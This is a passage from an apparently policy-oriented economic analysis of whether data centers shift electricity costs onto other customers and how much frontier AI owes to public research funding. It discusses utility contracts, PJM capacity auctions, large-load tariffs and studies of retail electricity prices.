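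The first contract could still be called a discount relative to the utility's average cost. That average is about 9.3 cents per kilowatt-hour with the data center included, and the center pays 8 cents, which leaves it about $44 million short. Martin and Peskoe note that experts disagree about whether to use average or marginal cost, and that a utility may use one measure in a general price review and another to defend a special deal. The added cost of serving the data center is the better test of whether other customers lose money, provided that it includes costs in later years, because a center that uses up spare capacity may force the utility to build its next plant sooner.

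### Confidential contracts

Most customers pay the standard published price for their class. A very large customer can often negotiate a special contract instead, usually with the commission's approval. If the contract price doesn't cover costs, the utility can try to recover the shortfall from other customers the next time the commission reviews its prices.

Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings about special contracts with data centers and found that commissions rarely reject these contracts and frequently approve them in short orders with little analysis. Few outsiders take part. Consumer groups and manufacturers hire lawyers and analysts for general price reviews because those directly affect everyone's bills. A special contract affects these groups only if it shifts costs, and finding out whether it does is expensive. Commissions also routinely grant the utility's request to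 keep the terms secret.

That secrecy limited the Harvard study too. Without the prices and cost figures, Martin and Peskoe could not say how many of the contracts were priced below cost or how much money other customers had lost. They do show that a commission could easily approve a subsidy without noticing. They acknowledge that some data centers might be overpaying, though they doubt that a utility could attract many customers that way.

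Duke Energy, a large utility, provides a well-documented example of cost shifting, though the case did not involve data centers. Duke was losing business to a more efficient power plant developer and offered one of its bigger customers a new contract worth a $325 million discount. Internal documents described a plan to "shift the cost of the discount" to Duke's other customers. The plan became public only because the developer sued.

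The rules for these contracts vary widely between states. Kentucky's commission allows discounts only while a utility has excess generating capacity, limits them to five years, and requires the price to exceed the marginal cost of serving the customer. It recently used those rules to reject a contract with a cryptocurrency company. Kansas lets its regulators approve a special rate to promote jobs and tax revenue, so a subsidy there can be deliberate and legal. Mississippi no longer lets its regulators review contracts between utilities and data centers.

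### Lines that everybody pays for

A data center may pay the full cost of its electricity while other customers pay for the lines that deliver it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) controls how utilities share the cost of interstate transmission lines. Each state commission then divides its utilities' share among households and businesses, using its own formula.

PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, approved $5 billion of new transmission in December 2023, citing the closure of old power plants and the growth of data centers, mostly in Virginia. Martin and Peskoe report that Maryland's utilities received about 10 percent of the cost and assign an average of 66 percent of their transmission costs to households. On those figures, Maryland households would cover roughly $330 million of the construction cost.

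According to Energy Connects' *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says*, Maryland's consumer advocate complained to FERC in 2026 that the state's homeowners will pay an extra $1.6 billion over ten years for projects that mainly serve data centers in other states. Some of that cost may be fair, since new regional lines also make the grid more reliable for Maryland. PJM divides half of the cost according to a simulation of who benefits.

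The cost of a line is easier to trace to its cause when the line connects a single data center to the existing grid. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reviewed utilities' planning documents for seven PJM states and counted $4.3 billion of such projects approved in 2024 (*New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs*, 2025). The group's *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills* adds that many of the connections cost between $25 million and $100 million, and that the equipment often stands on the data center's property. Energy Central's *The real cost of connecting data centers to the grid* reports that only 5 percent of the projects required data centers to pay their own connection costs.

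The $4.3 billion is a construction cost, which customers repay over decades. With the 7 percent return and 40-year life used above, they would pay about $410 million in the first year. Data centers also pay transmission charges, which cover part of this cost and may sometimes cover all of it. Martin and Peskoe describe an Ohio contract under which the utility AES first puts the cost of upgrades into everybody's transmission rates, while a separate state tariff is meant to recover it from the data center. The loss to other customers is therefore probably worth less than $4.3 billion in present value, but estimating how much less requires knowing what each data center pays.

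Data centers can also avoid part of the charge for shared lines by timing their electricity use. Many large customers pay for transmission according to how much power they take during the region's busiest hour of the year. If a data center switches to its own generators for that hour, its share of the cost falls and other customers' share rises. If the utility had known in advance that the center would do this, it could have saved money by building a smaller system, but Martin and Peskoe argue that utilities build for the center's full demand anyway.

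### What happens if the demand never arrives

Utilities have to start building years before a data center opens, and their forecasts are unreliable. A developer looking for the fastest connection may ask several utilities to serve the same project, and analysts can then count it more than once. Oncor, a Texas utility, announced 82 gigawatts of potential data center demand, as much as the entire Texas market used at its 2024 peak. If a utility builds for customers who never come, the remaining customers usually pay. The Regulatory Assistance Project, which advises regulators, says this happened in much of the United States in the 1980s.

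The usual remedy is a large-load tariff, a set of special terms for very big customers. AEP Ohio, which had stopped connecting new data centers, got one of the best-known in July 2025. It requires new data centers above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contracted for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The previous minimum was 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys. *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariff Presentation* (2025) reports that the 12 years include four years for the center to build up to full use, that a company with weak credit has to post collateral, and that one that wants to leave early has to give three years' notice and pay an exit fee.

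In the invented example, the return and depreciation on the new plant and lines come to $190 million a year. If the tariff is set to recover that full amount from the data center, but the center uses only half its capacity and has no minimum charge, it would pay $95 million and other customers would cover the remaining $95 million. A 65 percent minimum would reduce that shortfall to $66.5 million, and an 85 percent minimum would reduce it to $28.5 million.

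Amazon, Google and Microsoft backed a rival settlement, according to PUCO (2025), the Ohio commission. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's official advocate for households, says in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that the rival plan would have shifted more costs onto residential bills. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association also opposed the tariff the commission chose. In *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), it complains that the commission produced no analysis to support the tariff, and cites its own expert's testimony that the tariff could create several billion dollars in new costs for customers. It also points out that AEP told investors the minimum payments were raising its revenue. The tariff is supposed to raise revenue from data centers so that other customers don't have to pay it. The manufacturers would have a stronger case if guaranteed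 payments encouraged AEP to build more than anybody needs.

Such tariffs have spread quickly. RTO Insider's *large load tariffs* (2026) reports that a database run by the Smart Electric Power Alliance, an industry group, listed 77 of them by April 2026. CoBank, a lender to rural utilities, counts 53 that utilities proposed or regulators approved in 2025 alone.

A minimum payment protects other customers only if the price covers the cost of service. If a tariff charges 8 cents for service that costs 9.4 cents, as in the second version of the example, an 85 percent minimum secures only part of a payment that is already too low. The contract can also end long before the equipment wears out. If the equipment depreciates evenly over 40 years, the utility still has 70 percent of the cost to recover when a 12-year contract ends. A new customer may take over the capacity, but the utility's other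 customers bear the risk that nobody does.

AEP Ohio's neighbors identified another gap. PJM spreads part of the cost of new regional lines across all its utilities according to how much electricity each one sells. If AEP builds lines for data centers that never open, its costs rise but its sales don't, so customers in other states have to help pay for the lines, and AEP Ohio's tariff can't prevent that.

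The tariff also doesn't cover power plants, because other companies generate the electricity that AEP Ohio delivers. In states where the utility owns the plants, far more money is at risk. Indiana Michigan Power expected data centers to raise its peak demand from 2,800 to 7,000 megawatts, and estimated that it could spend up to $17 billion on new plants to serve them. It proposed a 90 percent minimum payment for 20 years. Consumer advocates also wanted it to keep those plants in a separate account that only data centers would pay for. Amazon objected that customers would take nearly all the risk while the utility's shareholders kept the profit.

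### The White House pledge and the federal rules

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to build, bring or buy the new power their data centers need and to pay for all the grid upgrades required to deliver it. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the power and equipment whether or not they use them. If the companies kept these promises as written, they would avoid most of the cost shifts described above.

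But the pledge is voluntary, and the Regulatory Assistance Project notes that it doesn't directly change any state or federal policy. Evergreen Action, a climate campaign group, objects in *Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Is No Substitute for Real Accountability* (2026) that companies face no consequences for breaking it. Whether a promise to pay becomes enforceable depends on the contract or tariff that a utility and its regulator later write. In July the administration extended the pledge to governors, state legislators, developers and power providers, and the EPA (2026) said it would now cover 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses.

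According to a presidential proclamation, the companies also guarantee that data centers' energy needs will not raise household electricity costs at all. This goes further than ending subsidies, because a company could pay for every plant and line it uses and still raise household bills by bidding up the price of electricity from existing plants, which is a pecuniary externality. The Regulatory Assistance Project expects the companies to struggle to keep this promise, because data centers have already contributed to higher household bills in parts of PJM.

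Binding rules on connections are still being negotiated. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to defend their rules for connecting large customers or propose better ones, including rules to prevent cost shifting. Commissioner Judy Chang doubted that individually negotiated agreements would be enough to protect other customers. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) reports that Chang saw a need for a standard agreement on recovering costs.

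PJM separately wanted the power to cut off large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The grid operators filed their connection proposals on November 16. Under its proposal, PJM would study new power plants and new large customers together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Other operators' proposals focused on cost transparency or on customers that bring their own capacity. FERC can use these proposals to change how utilities share the cost of transmission, but each state commission will still decide how much of its utilities' share goes onto household bills.

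## Have data centers raised other people's electricity bills?

From 2019 to 2024, American electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation. In 2025, the average household price rose more than twice as fast as inflation, Rivera Rivota and colleagues report, and many people blamed data centers. Estimates of data centers' effect on bills conflict, in large part because they cover different years and different parts of the bill. The market monitor of PJM, the largest US grid, attributes billions of dollars in charges to data centers, while a national study finds that they made household electricity cheaper.

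### How PJM's capacity auction works

The billions come from a capacity market, an auction in which PJM pays power plants to be available at future times of peak demand. Plants earn this on top of what they get for selling electricity. PJM forecasts the peak, adds a reserve, and draws up a demand curve, which shows how much it will pay for each amount of capacity. Plant owners name the lowest price they would accept. PJM takes the cheapest offers first until supply meets the curve, and every plant it takes gets the same price, even if its owner asked for less.

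In the July 2026 auction, which covers the year from June 2028, PJM (2026) bought 138,318 megawatts at $325 per megawatt per day:

> 138,318 × $325 × 365 ≈ $16.4 billion

A household that draws 2 kilowatts at the peak would account for about $237 of that, compared with $21 at the price for the year starting June 2024. The prices below come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator. The data-center figures come from PJM's market monitor.

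| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Data-center demand in PJM's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (at the cap) | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (at the cap) | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (at the cap) | 21,470 MW |

PJM and Pennsylvania's governor agreed to the cap after the first jump, and it also covers the auction scheduled for December 2026. Utility Dive reports that it saved buyers $3.2 billion for 2026/27. For 2028/29, according to Power Magazine, the price without a cap would have been $554.72 and the total about $29.7 billion, so the cap saved $13.3 billion. But the cap doesn't add generating capacity, and the last auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement.

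### How much of the increase did data centers cause?

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, recalculated the results of PJM's capacity auctions with data centers removed from the demand forecast. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers. Over four auctions, the amount attributed to data centers is $29.4 billion, nearly half of the $63.6 billion total reported in Howland's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

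The data centers' share has fallen from about 63 percent in the first auction to 45 percent in the second, 40 percent in the third and 38 percent in the fourth, even though their demand has nearly tripled. The price cap is one reason, because once the price reaches it, extra demand causes a shortage instead of a higher charge. PJM would have spent $10.1 billion of the uncapped $29.7 billion without data centers, which makes their share of the uncapped total about two-thirds.

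That $10.1 billion also implies that much of the increase has other causes. Without data centers, the price would still have been about $200, seven times the 2024/25 level, even if PJM had bought just as much capacity.

Utility Dive reports that data centers not yet built accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in charges attributed to data centers for 2027/28. If the demand forecast is too high, customers will pay more because of a shortage that doesn't happen.

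A different method gives data centers a smaller role. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, studied the first jump, from about $29 to $270. They work for the consultancy E3. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. They attribute $121 of the $241 increase to growth in peak demand, and PJM's figures suggest that data centers made up about 93 percent of that growth. Plant closures and stricter rules added $171, while two smaller changes took off $50. Demand growth was therefore about half of the net increase, but 41 percent of everything that pushed the price up.

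The two methods differ in how they treat causes that work together. Suppose a grid has 5 gigawatts to spare, data centers add 5 gigawatts of demand, and 5 gigawatts of old plants close, leaving the grid 5 gigawatts short. Either removing the data centers or keeping the old plants would end the shortage. The monitor's method would therefore attribute the whole price spike to data centers, but the same method could also attribute all of it to the closures. Beer and colleagues avoid this by introducing the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the effect of each. In this example, they would attribute half the spike to each cause.

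The monitor estimates what customers would have paid without data centers, while E3 divides responsibility among all the causes. They also cover different demand. E3 counts one year's growth from all sources, 3.2 gigawatts, and the monitor removes every data center from its calculation, including those that have run for years.

Industry funding is a reason for caution about E3's result, but Synapse Energy Economics, working for Washington's consumer advocate, names some of the same causes. Its *Drivers of PJM's Capacity Market Price Surge and the DC Impact* (2025) points out that PJM changed how much capacity it credits to each plant, and that it left some plants out of the auction while paying them under separate contracts to stay open.

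Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, go further and blame PJM's modeling. They estimate that the modeling errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on AI infrastructure and offers its rebuilt version of PJM's model only to clients. Even if they are right, data centers could still have raised the price, because a badly designed auction makes any growth in demand more expensive.

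### From the auction to the bill

The monitor also calculates the effect on the price of wholesale power, which utilities buy for their customers. In the first half of 2026, a megawatt-hour cost $114.50, including capacity and transmission. It would have cost $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity charges. The difference is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility passes all of it on, a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month pays about $10 more each month.

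The monitor's estimate excludes any effect of data centers on energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026). The wholesale price had risen by $38 in a year, and about $23 of that was for the electricity itself. Data centers probably account for some of the $23, because higher demand brings more expensive plants into use, but fuel prices and the weather matter too.

However, many customers don't pay the full auction price. PJM warns that its $16.4 billion figure is not the total cost to customers, because some suppliers own power plants or have already signed contracts at other prices. A utility with its own plants earns back in the auction much of what it pays. This helps explain why customers of Dominion, the main utility in Virginia's data center region, saw only a small increase, as Beer and colleagues report. Some of the largest increases were in Pennsylvania and Maryland, where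 customers depend more on the market.

### Studies of retail prices

Other studies start with what customers paid. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) compares states. *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), from NJSPL, a policy lab at Rutgers University, compares ZIP codes and utility territories. Beer and colleagues also summarize a study of counties by Yue and Zeng at Georgia Tech and a study of state averages by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

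| Study | Method | Period | Researchers or funder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring Analytics | Reruns auctions without data centers | Delivery years 2025/26 to 2028/29 | PJM's market monitor | $29.4 billion in capacity charges |
| Beer and colleagues | Divides one price jump among its causes | 2024/25 to 2025/26 | E3, funded by the Data Center Coalition | Demand growth caused about half |
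| Watten and colleagues | Compares states, using a 1947 highway plan | 2015–2024 | EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund, and Watershed, a software company | 10 percent more data-center capacity lowered household prices by about 0.4 percent |
| Berkeley Lab | Correlates prices with demand growth by state | 2019–2025 | Federal laboratory | Prices generally fell where demand grew fastest, except in PJM |
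| Georgia Tech | Compares counties before and after a data center opens | 2010–2024 | University | Household prices rose 3.6 percent in some counties |
| NJSPL | Compares ZIP codes and utility territories | 2014–2024 | University | No robust effect |

A simple comparison of states can mislead because developers look for cheap power. If data centers go where prices are low and likely to stay low, they will seem to have caused the low prices. Watten and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, something that influences where data centers go but affects electricity prices in no other way. They chose the length of highway assigned to each state in the 1947 interstate plan, because data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow interstates.

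Watten and colleagues first use highway length to predict how much data-center capacity each state would have. They then test whether household electricity prices are lower where the predicted capacity is higher. Highways also affected where people and businesses settled, so both steps adjust for population and economic output.

Highway length is a rather weak instrument, meaning that it predicts data centers only loosely. Its F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 7.8 in the preferred version, and researchers generally want at least 10. Ordinary error margins can't be trusted when an instrument is this weak, so the paper uses a test that remains valid. This test still rules out a price increase, but the plausible range is wide, from a fall of about 0.1 percent to a fall of 1.2 percent for each 10 percent of extra capacity.

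For 2019 to 2024 alone, F is better, at 21.6, but the estimated effect is half as large. Watten and colleagues calculate that data centers cut the average household's rate by 6 percent over those years, but they use the estimate for the whole decade. The estimate for 2019 to 2024 would give a little under 3 percent.

Some doubts would remain even with a stronger instrument. The highway plan never changes, so Watten and colleagues have to compare different states in the same region rather than the same state over time. States with long highways are usually large, and distance affects the cost of delivering power, but the main results do not adjust for land area. Comparing neighbors can also miss a price increase they share, and a regional capacity auction produces that kind of increase. The researchers tested for effects across state borders, but their instrument was far too weak for that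 test (F = 0.6).

Still, the result makes economic sense because new sales help cover the grid's fixed costs. In the researchers' model, the price falls if the cost of producing one more unit and keeping enough capacity for it is below the current average. In PJM, capacity for a customer with constant demand cost about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour at the 2024/25 price, and it costs nearly 1.4 cents at $325 per megawatt-day.

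The study's data end in 2024, and the first high capacity price took effect in June 2025, so none of the $29.4 billion had reached customers' bills during the study period. The study's result and the monitor's estimates can therefore both be right, because they describe different periods. Watten and colleagues also warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse their result, and that utilities could build for demand that never arrives.

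The local studies also stop in 2024. NJSPL researchers linked 2,277 data centers to household bills in 24 states. Monthly bills averaged $164 and were $2.09 higher in ZIP codes with a data center. When the researchers compared only places with similar earlier bills, the difference shrank to 90 cents and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant effect across utility territories, the level at which regulators set prices. They note that a study of ZIP codes can't isolate regional capacity costs and that most of the data centers in the sample predate the AI boom.

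The Georgia Tech result is the main exception among the local studies. In counties that share a utility with few others, household prices rose by 3.6 percent and industrial prices by 6.6 percent after a data center opened. Yue and Zeng found no clear effect elsewhere, perhaps because large utilities spread their costs over many counties. The finding may be a poor guide to today's projects, since the median center in the study drew only 10 megawatts. It also covers only the first three years, when a utility may have paid for new equipment but not yet sold much more power.

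PJM already stands out in Berkeley Lab's figures, which run through 2025 and show only a correlation. The trend may be changing outside PJM as well. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that prices in Texas, which had been falling after adjustment for inflation, rose in 2025.

### A projection for Texas

Texas has no capacity market, so scarcity raises the price of electricity itself. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of completing all 371 announced projects by 2030, with a total demand of 38.9 gigawatts. The model assumes that the state builds the plants and lines to serve them at the lowest cost.

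Under 2023 weather, modeled household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour between May and October, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of this and new transmission for the rest. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather the model uses. The increase drops to 0.92 cents if developers can build gas plants beside the data centers.

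Zhou and colleagues say these figures are not forecasts of actual bills. Developers will probably not finish every project, and with half the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase falls from 1.12 to 0.71 cents. The result also depends on how the model prices scarcity. When the researchers simulated Texas's actual rules for pricing reserves, the wholesale part alone was between 2.3 and 2.9 cents in four of the five weather years.

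### Is a higher market price a subsidy?

Data centers would receive an explicit subsidy if they paid less than it costs to supply them, but when the capacity price rises, they pay the higher price too. If each megawatt of demand requires a megawatt of capacity, data centers would pay about $2.5 billion a year for the 21,470 megawatts in PJM's latest forecast. The monitor's $6.3 billion includes this amount, so other customers would pay the remaining $3.8 billion or so.

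Most of the $3.8 billion is a pecuniary externality, because higher prices transfer money from customers to the owners of power plants. New plants and upgrades provided only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts that PJM bought, so nearly all the money goes to plants that already existed. Some of those plants might have closed at a lower price, and the cost of keeping them open is a resource cost rather than a transfer.

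HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026) describes a national model with similar results. In it, Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang consider a 2035 scenario in which nobody builds new power plants for data centers. Power generators earn about $60 billion more a year and fuel suppliers $20 billion more, while output in the rest of the economy falls by about $20 billion, or 0.07 percent of GDP. The transfer to generators and fuel suppliers is therefore several times larger than the lost output.

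A data center can pay more than the added cost of serving it and still push up the market price of electricity for its neighbors. E3's finding of no evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers is therefore consistent with rising bills in PJM. The E3 study, which Amazon funded, covered Amazon data centers in four utility territories and found that each paid on average $3.4 million more than the added cost of serving it.

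The monitor wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction so they stop raising the price for everyone else. The usual objection is that a megawatt of demand from air conditioning raises the price as much as a megawatt from computing. Charging only new customers for scarcity assumes that existing customers have a right to the old price.

That objection is weaker because supply responds slowly. In an ordinary market, a high price attracts new sellers and then falls. In PJM, bringing a new plant online has historically taken eight years, according to Beer and colleagues, so the high price mostly benefits existing plant owners for a long time. Governments have good reason to protect households from such a transfer, especially since about a quarter of American households could not pay an electricity bill in full in 2024. But the transfer goes to plant owners, so adding it to the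 cost of tax breaks would overstate what data centers receive.

Some parts of the burden do fit the definition of an explicit subsidy. If PJM buys capacity for data centers that never open, other customers will have to cover the $2.5 billion those data centers would have paid. PJM also proposed a special purchase of about 15 gigawatts from new plants, with contracts of up to 15 years. Data centers will get a subsidy if PJM spreads any cost above the capped auction price over all customers, but not if it charges that cost to the data centers that need the plants.

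In the Texas model, reinforcing the grid to serve the new data centers costs $2.7 billion a year. The data centers pay about $0.8 billion of this, and other customers pay the remaining $1.9 billion. The $1.9 billion is an explicit subsidy, except to the extent that the new lines also benefit those other customers.

The price cap is harder to classify as a subsidy. If all the forecast data centers open, it saves them about $1.8 billion a year compared with the uncapped price. Plant owners bear that cost, and households get the same discount per megawatt. The cap is a subsidy to every buyer if the benchmark is the price that owners could otherwise have charged, but it may not be one if the benchmark is the cost of running an old plant.

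The shortage also raises every customer's risk of blackouts, because PJM's reserves are now too thin to meet its standard of no more than one shortage event in ten years. Data centers do not compensate other customers for the risk they add, so they receive an implicit subsidy. Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang could not estimate its size, because their model uses yearly totals and blackouts depend on a few extreme hours.

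## How much does frontier AI owe to public research money?

Governments funded AI research decades before they waived tax on servers. Frontier models are neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Office of Naval Research funded work on neural networks by Jay McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when many researchers had dismissed the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine*. NSF also lists grants to Hinton and John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but does not give the amounts.

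The Canadian sums are better known. In 2004, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, to start a neural-computation program, which Hinton led for ten years (CIFAR, 2024). It cost about C$10 million over that decade, most of it public money. The federal innovation ministry, ISED, gave CIFAR C$154 million between 1987 and 2021, but CIFAR supports research in many fields. Canada spent far more on AI after neural networks had succeeded. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) puts the first phase of the national strategy at C$125 million from 2017 to 2022.

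Public universities also trained many of the people who built the industry. Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, wrote the image-recognition program that made neural networks famous in 2012. A few months later, Google bought their company, which had no products, for $44 million. Sutskever went on to co-found OpenAI.

It is hard to say how much of today's AI these grants produced. NSF's *Impacts from Investments* links chatbots to its support for Andrew Barto, who helped found reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good actions. But an agency describing its own successes will leave out the projects that failed. Even according to the Golden Goose Award, which celebrates federally funded research, neural networks had limited success until the 2010s, when data and computing power grew enormously. Companies supplied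 much of that computing power, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models. If the grants, the chips and the data were all necessary, an analyst could credit any one of them with the whole result, just as an analyst could blame a jump in PJM's capacity price entirely on either data centers or plant closures.

### How much current funding reaches developers

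NSF spends $700 million a year on AI researchers and research infrastructure, according to the Association of American Universities' *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026). *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, which works out to NSF's yearly amount about every nine hours.

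Frontier developers get little of the NSF money directly. Some of it pays for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft joined that program as partners when it started in 2024, GovExec (2026) reports. According to NSF, another $75 million goes to a project led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science, to which Nvidia added $77 million. Anyone can use the results, including frontier developers.

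The largest new program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) counts commitments from more than 15 agencies, and much of that money is for research on subjects such as childhood cancer, nuclear materials and space data. In July 2026, the Department of Energy selected the first 278 projects from a call worth $293 million. Skinner probably confuses this call with the total for all agencies when reporting that those projects share up to $5 billion.

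Universities lead 168 of the Genesis Mission projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). About 138 other companies are taking part without leading a project, and some may be paid for AI services. But Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that eleven companies promised the program $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. Credits cost a company less than their list price, and they get scientists used to its products. Anyone who counts Genesis grants as support for the industry should still subtract what these donations cost the donors.

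The government's supercomputers are more likely to involve a subsidy. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*, a budget document for fiscal 2027, requests $1.2 billion for an office that received nothing in 2026. The money would help buy AI supercomputers for the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories and pay to run them. The White House says the president's budget would take the $1.2 billion from unspent infrastructure funds and put it toward seven supercomputers.

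Some of these machines come from partnerships in which a company and a laboratory share the computing. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal* cites a Reuters report that Oak Ridge provides the site for one such cluster, Lux, while AMD and its partners pay for the hardware. The companies get a subsidy if their share of the computing is worth more than they contribute. Suppose they supply $300 million of equipment, the laboratory supplies $60 million of space, power and staff, and each side gets half the computing. The companies would get $180 million worth back, so they would be subsidizing the laboratory. If they kept 90 percent of the computing, they would get $324 million worth back, a subsidy of $24 million.

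The same budget proposal would cut funding for much of the research base. The Energy Department's Office of Science would get $7.1 billion, a cut of about $1.1 billion, or 13 percent according to FedScoop. NSF would lose about $4.6 billion, or 54 percent of its budget according to AAU. Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If Congress approved the request, the government would spend more on AI computers and much less on the kind of university research that produced neural networks.

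### Chip grants and equity stakes

The 2022 CHIPS and Science Act set aside $39 billion to help companies build and expand chip factories in the United States, in addition to a tax credit. These grants are explicit subsidies to chip makers, but AI developers benefit only if they make chips cheaper or more plentiful. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's best chips, won up to $6.6 billion for its factories in Arizona. Much of that money offsets the higher cost of building in America. As long as AI chips are scarce, their price depends mainly on what buyers will pay, so little of the grant is likely to reach OpenAI or Anthropic as a discount.

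A grant is a smaller subsidy if the government gets shares in return. Intel announced in August 2025 that the government would take a 9.9 percent stake in exchange for $8.9 billion, which Washington had already awarded the company under two programs. The government got 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. At that day's closing price of $24.80, they were worth about $10.7 billion. Intel had already received $2.2 billion in grants without giving up any shares, so its net subsidy was

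> $2.2 billion + $8.9 billion − $10.7 billion ≈ $0.4 billion

The $11.1 billion of public money is nearly thirty times the size of the actual subsidy. Later changes in the share price affect the government's return on its investment, but they don't change how much it gave away in 2025.

### Buying a service is different from supporting a company

Governments are also customers. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI First* (Yau, Haugen and colleagues, 2026), a report for a progressive climate think tank, argues that federal purchasing, especially for the military and surveillance, props up the industry's business model. Losing a big customer would hurt any supplier, whether or not the purchases were subsidies. If the Pentagon pays $200 million for work that would cost another buyer the same, it has received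 what it paid for. The subsidy is the amount by which a government overpays, or the whole price if it buys something it has no use for just to keep the seller in business.

AI companies sometimes give the government a discount. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1, presumably hoping to win paying customers later.

The Energy Department uses both kinds of deal at Oak Ridge. Its *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) describes Lux as a joint investment, while the larger Discovery machine is an ordinary competitive purchase from HPE. The government's payment for Discovery should not count as a subsidy unless the price was too high.

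### Why using old research for free is not a discount

Under the definitions used for fossil fuels, the subsidy from published research is zero, however much AI developers gained from it. Letting one more company read Hopfield's 1982 paper costs essentially nothing, so a company that reads it for free gets no explicit subsidy. Reading it also imposes no cost on anyone else, so there is no implicit subsidy.

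The original spending is also sunk, so a charge today cannot change what governments decided in the 1980s. Rivals can read the same papers, so if competition between them is strong, much of the benefit goes to customers through lower prices and better products.

Unlike published papers, trained researchers can work for only one employer at a time. But companies have to outbid their rivals for them, so most of the value of their public training goes into their salaries. A company gains more from exclusive access to something public. If an agency gave a single developer an unpublished dataset, that developer would gain an advantage it would otherwise have had to buy.

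### Three ways to put a price on it

An analyst can estimate the value of the public's contribution in three main ways. **Historical cost** is what taxpayers spent, plus interest. **Replacement cost** is what a company would have to spend today to reproduce the publicly funded knowledge. The third measure is the **royalty or equity share** that a private owner of that knowledge would have demanded.

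Suppose a government spent $1 million a year for ten years on a program like CIFAR's, with the last payment 13 years ago. The companies that use its results now have $100 billion in yearly revenue and a combined value of $1 trillion. To reproduce the work, they would need 40 researchers costing $1 million a year each for ten years. The table uses a 5 percent interest rate. Its last column assumes that only one research program in ten succeeds, so a funder also has to pay for nine failures.

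| Method | Counting only the successful program | Counting nine failures too |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cost | $24 million | $240 million |
| Replacement cost | $320 million | $3.2 billion |
| Royalty of 1 percent of revenue for 20 years | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Equity share of 1 percent | $10 billion | $10 billion |

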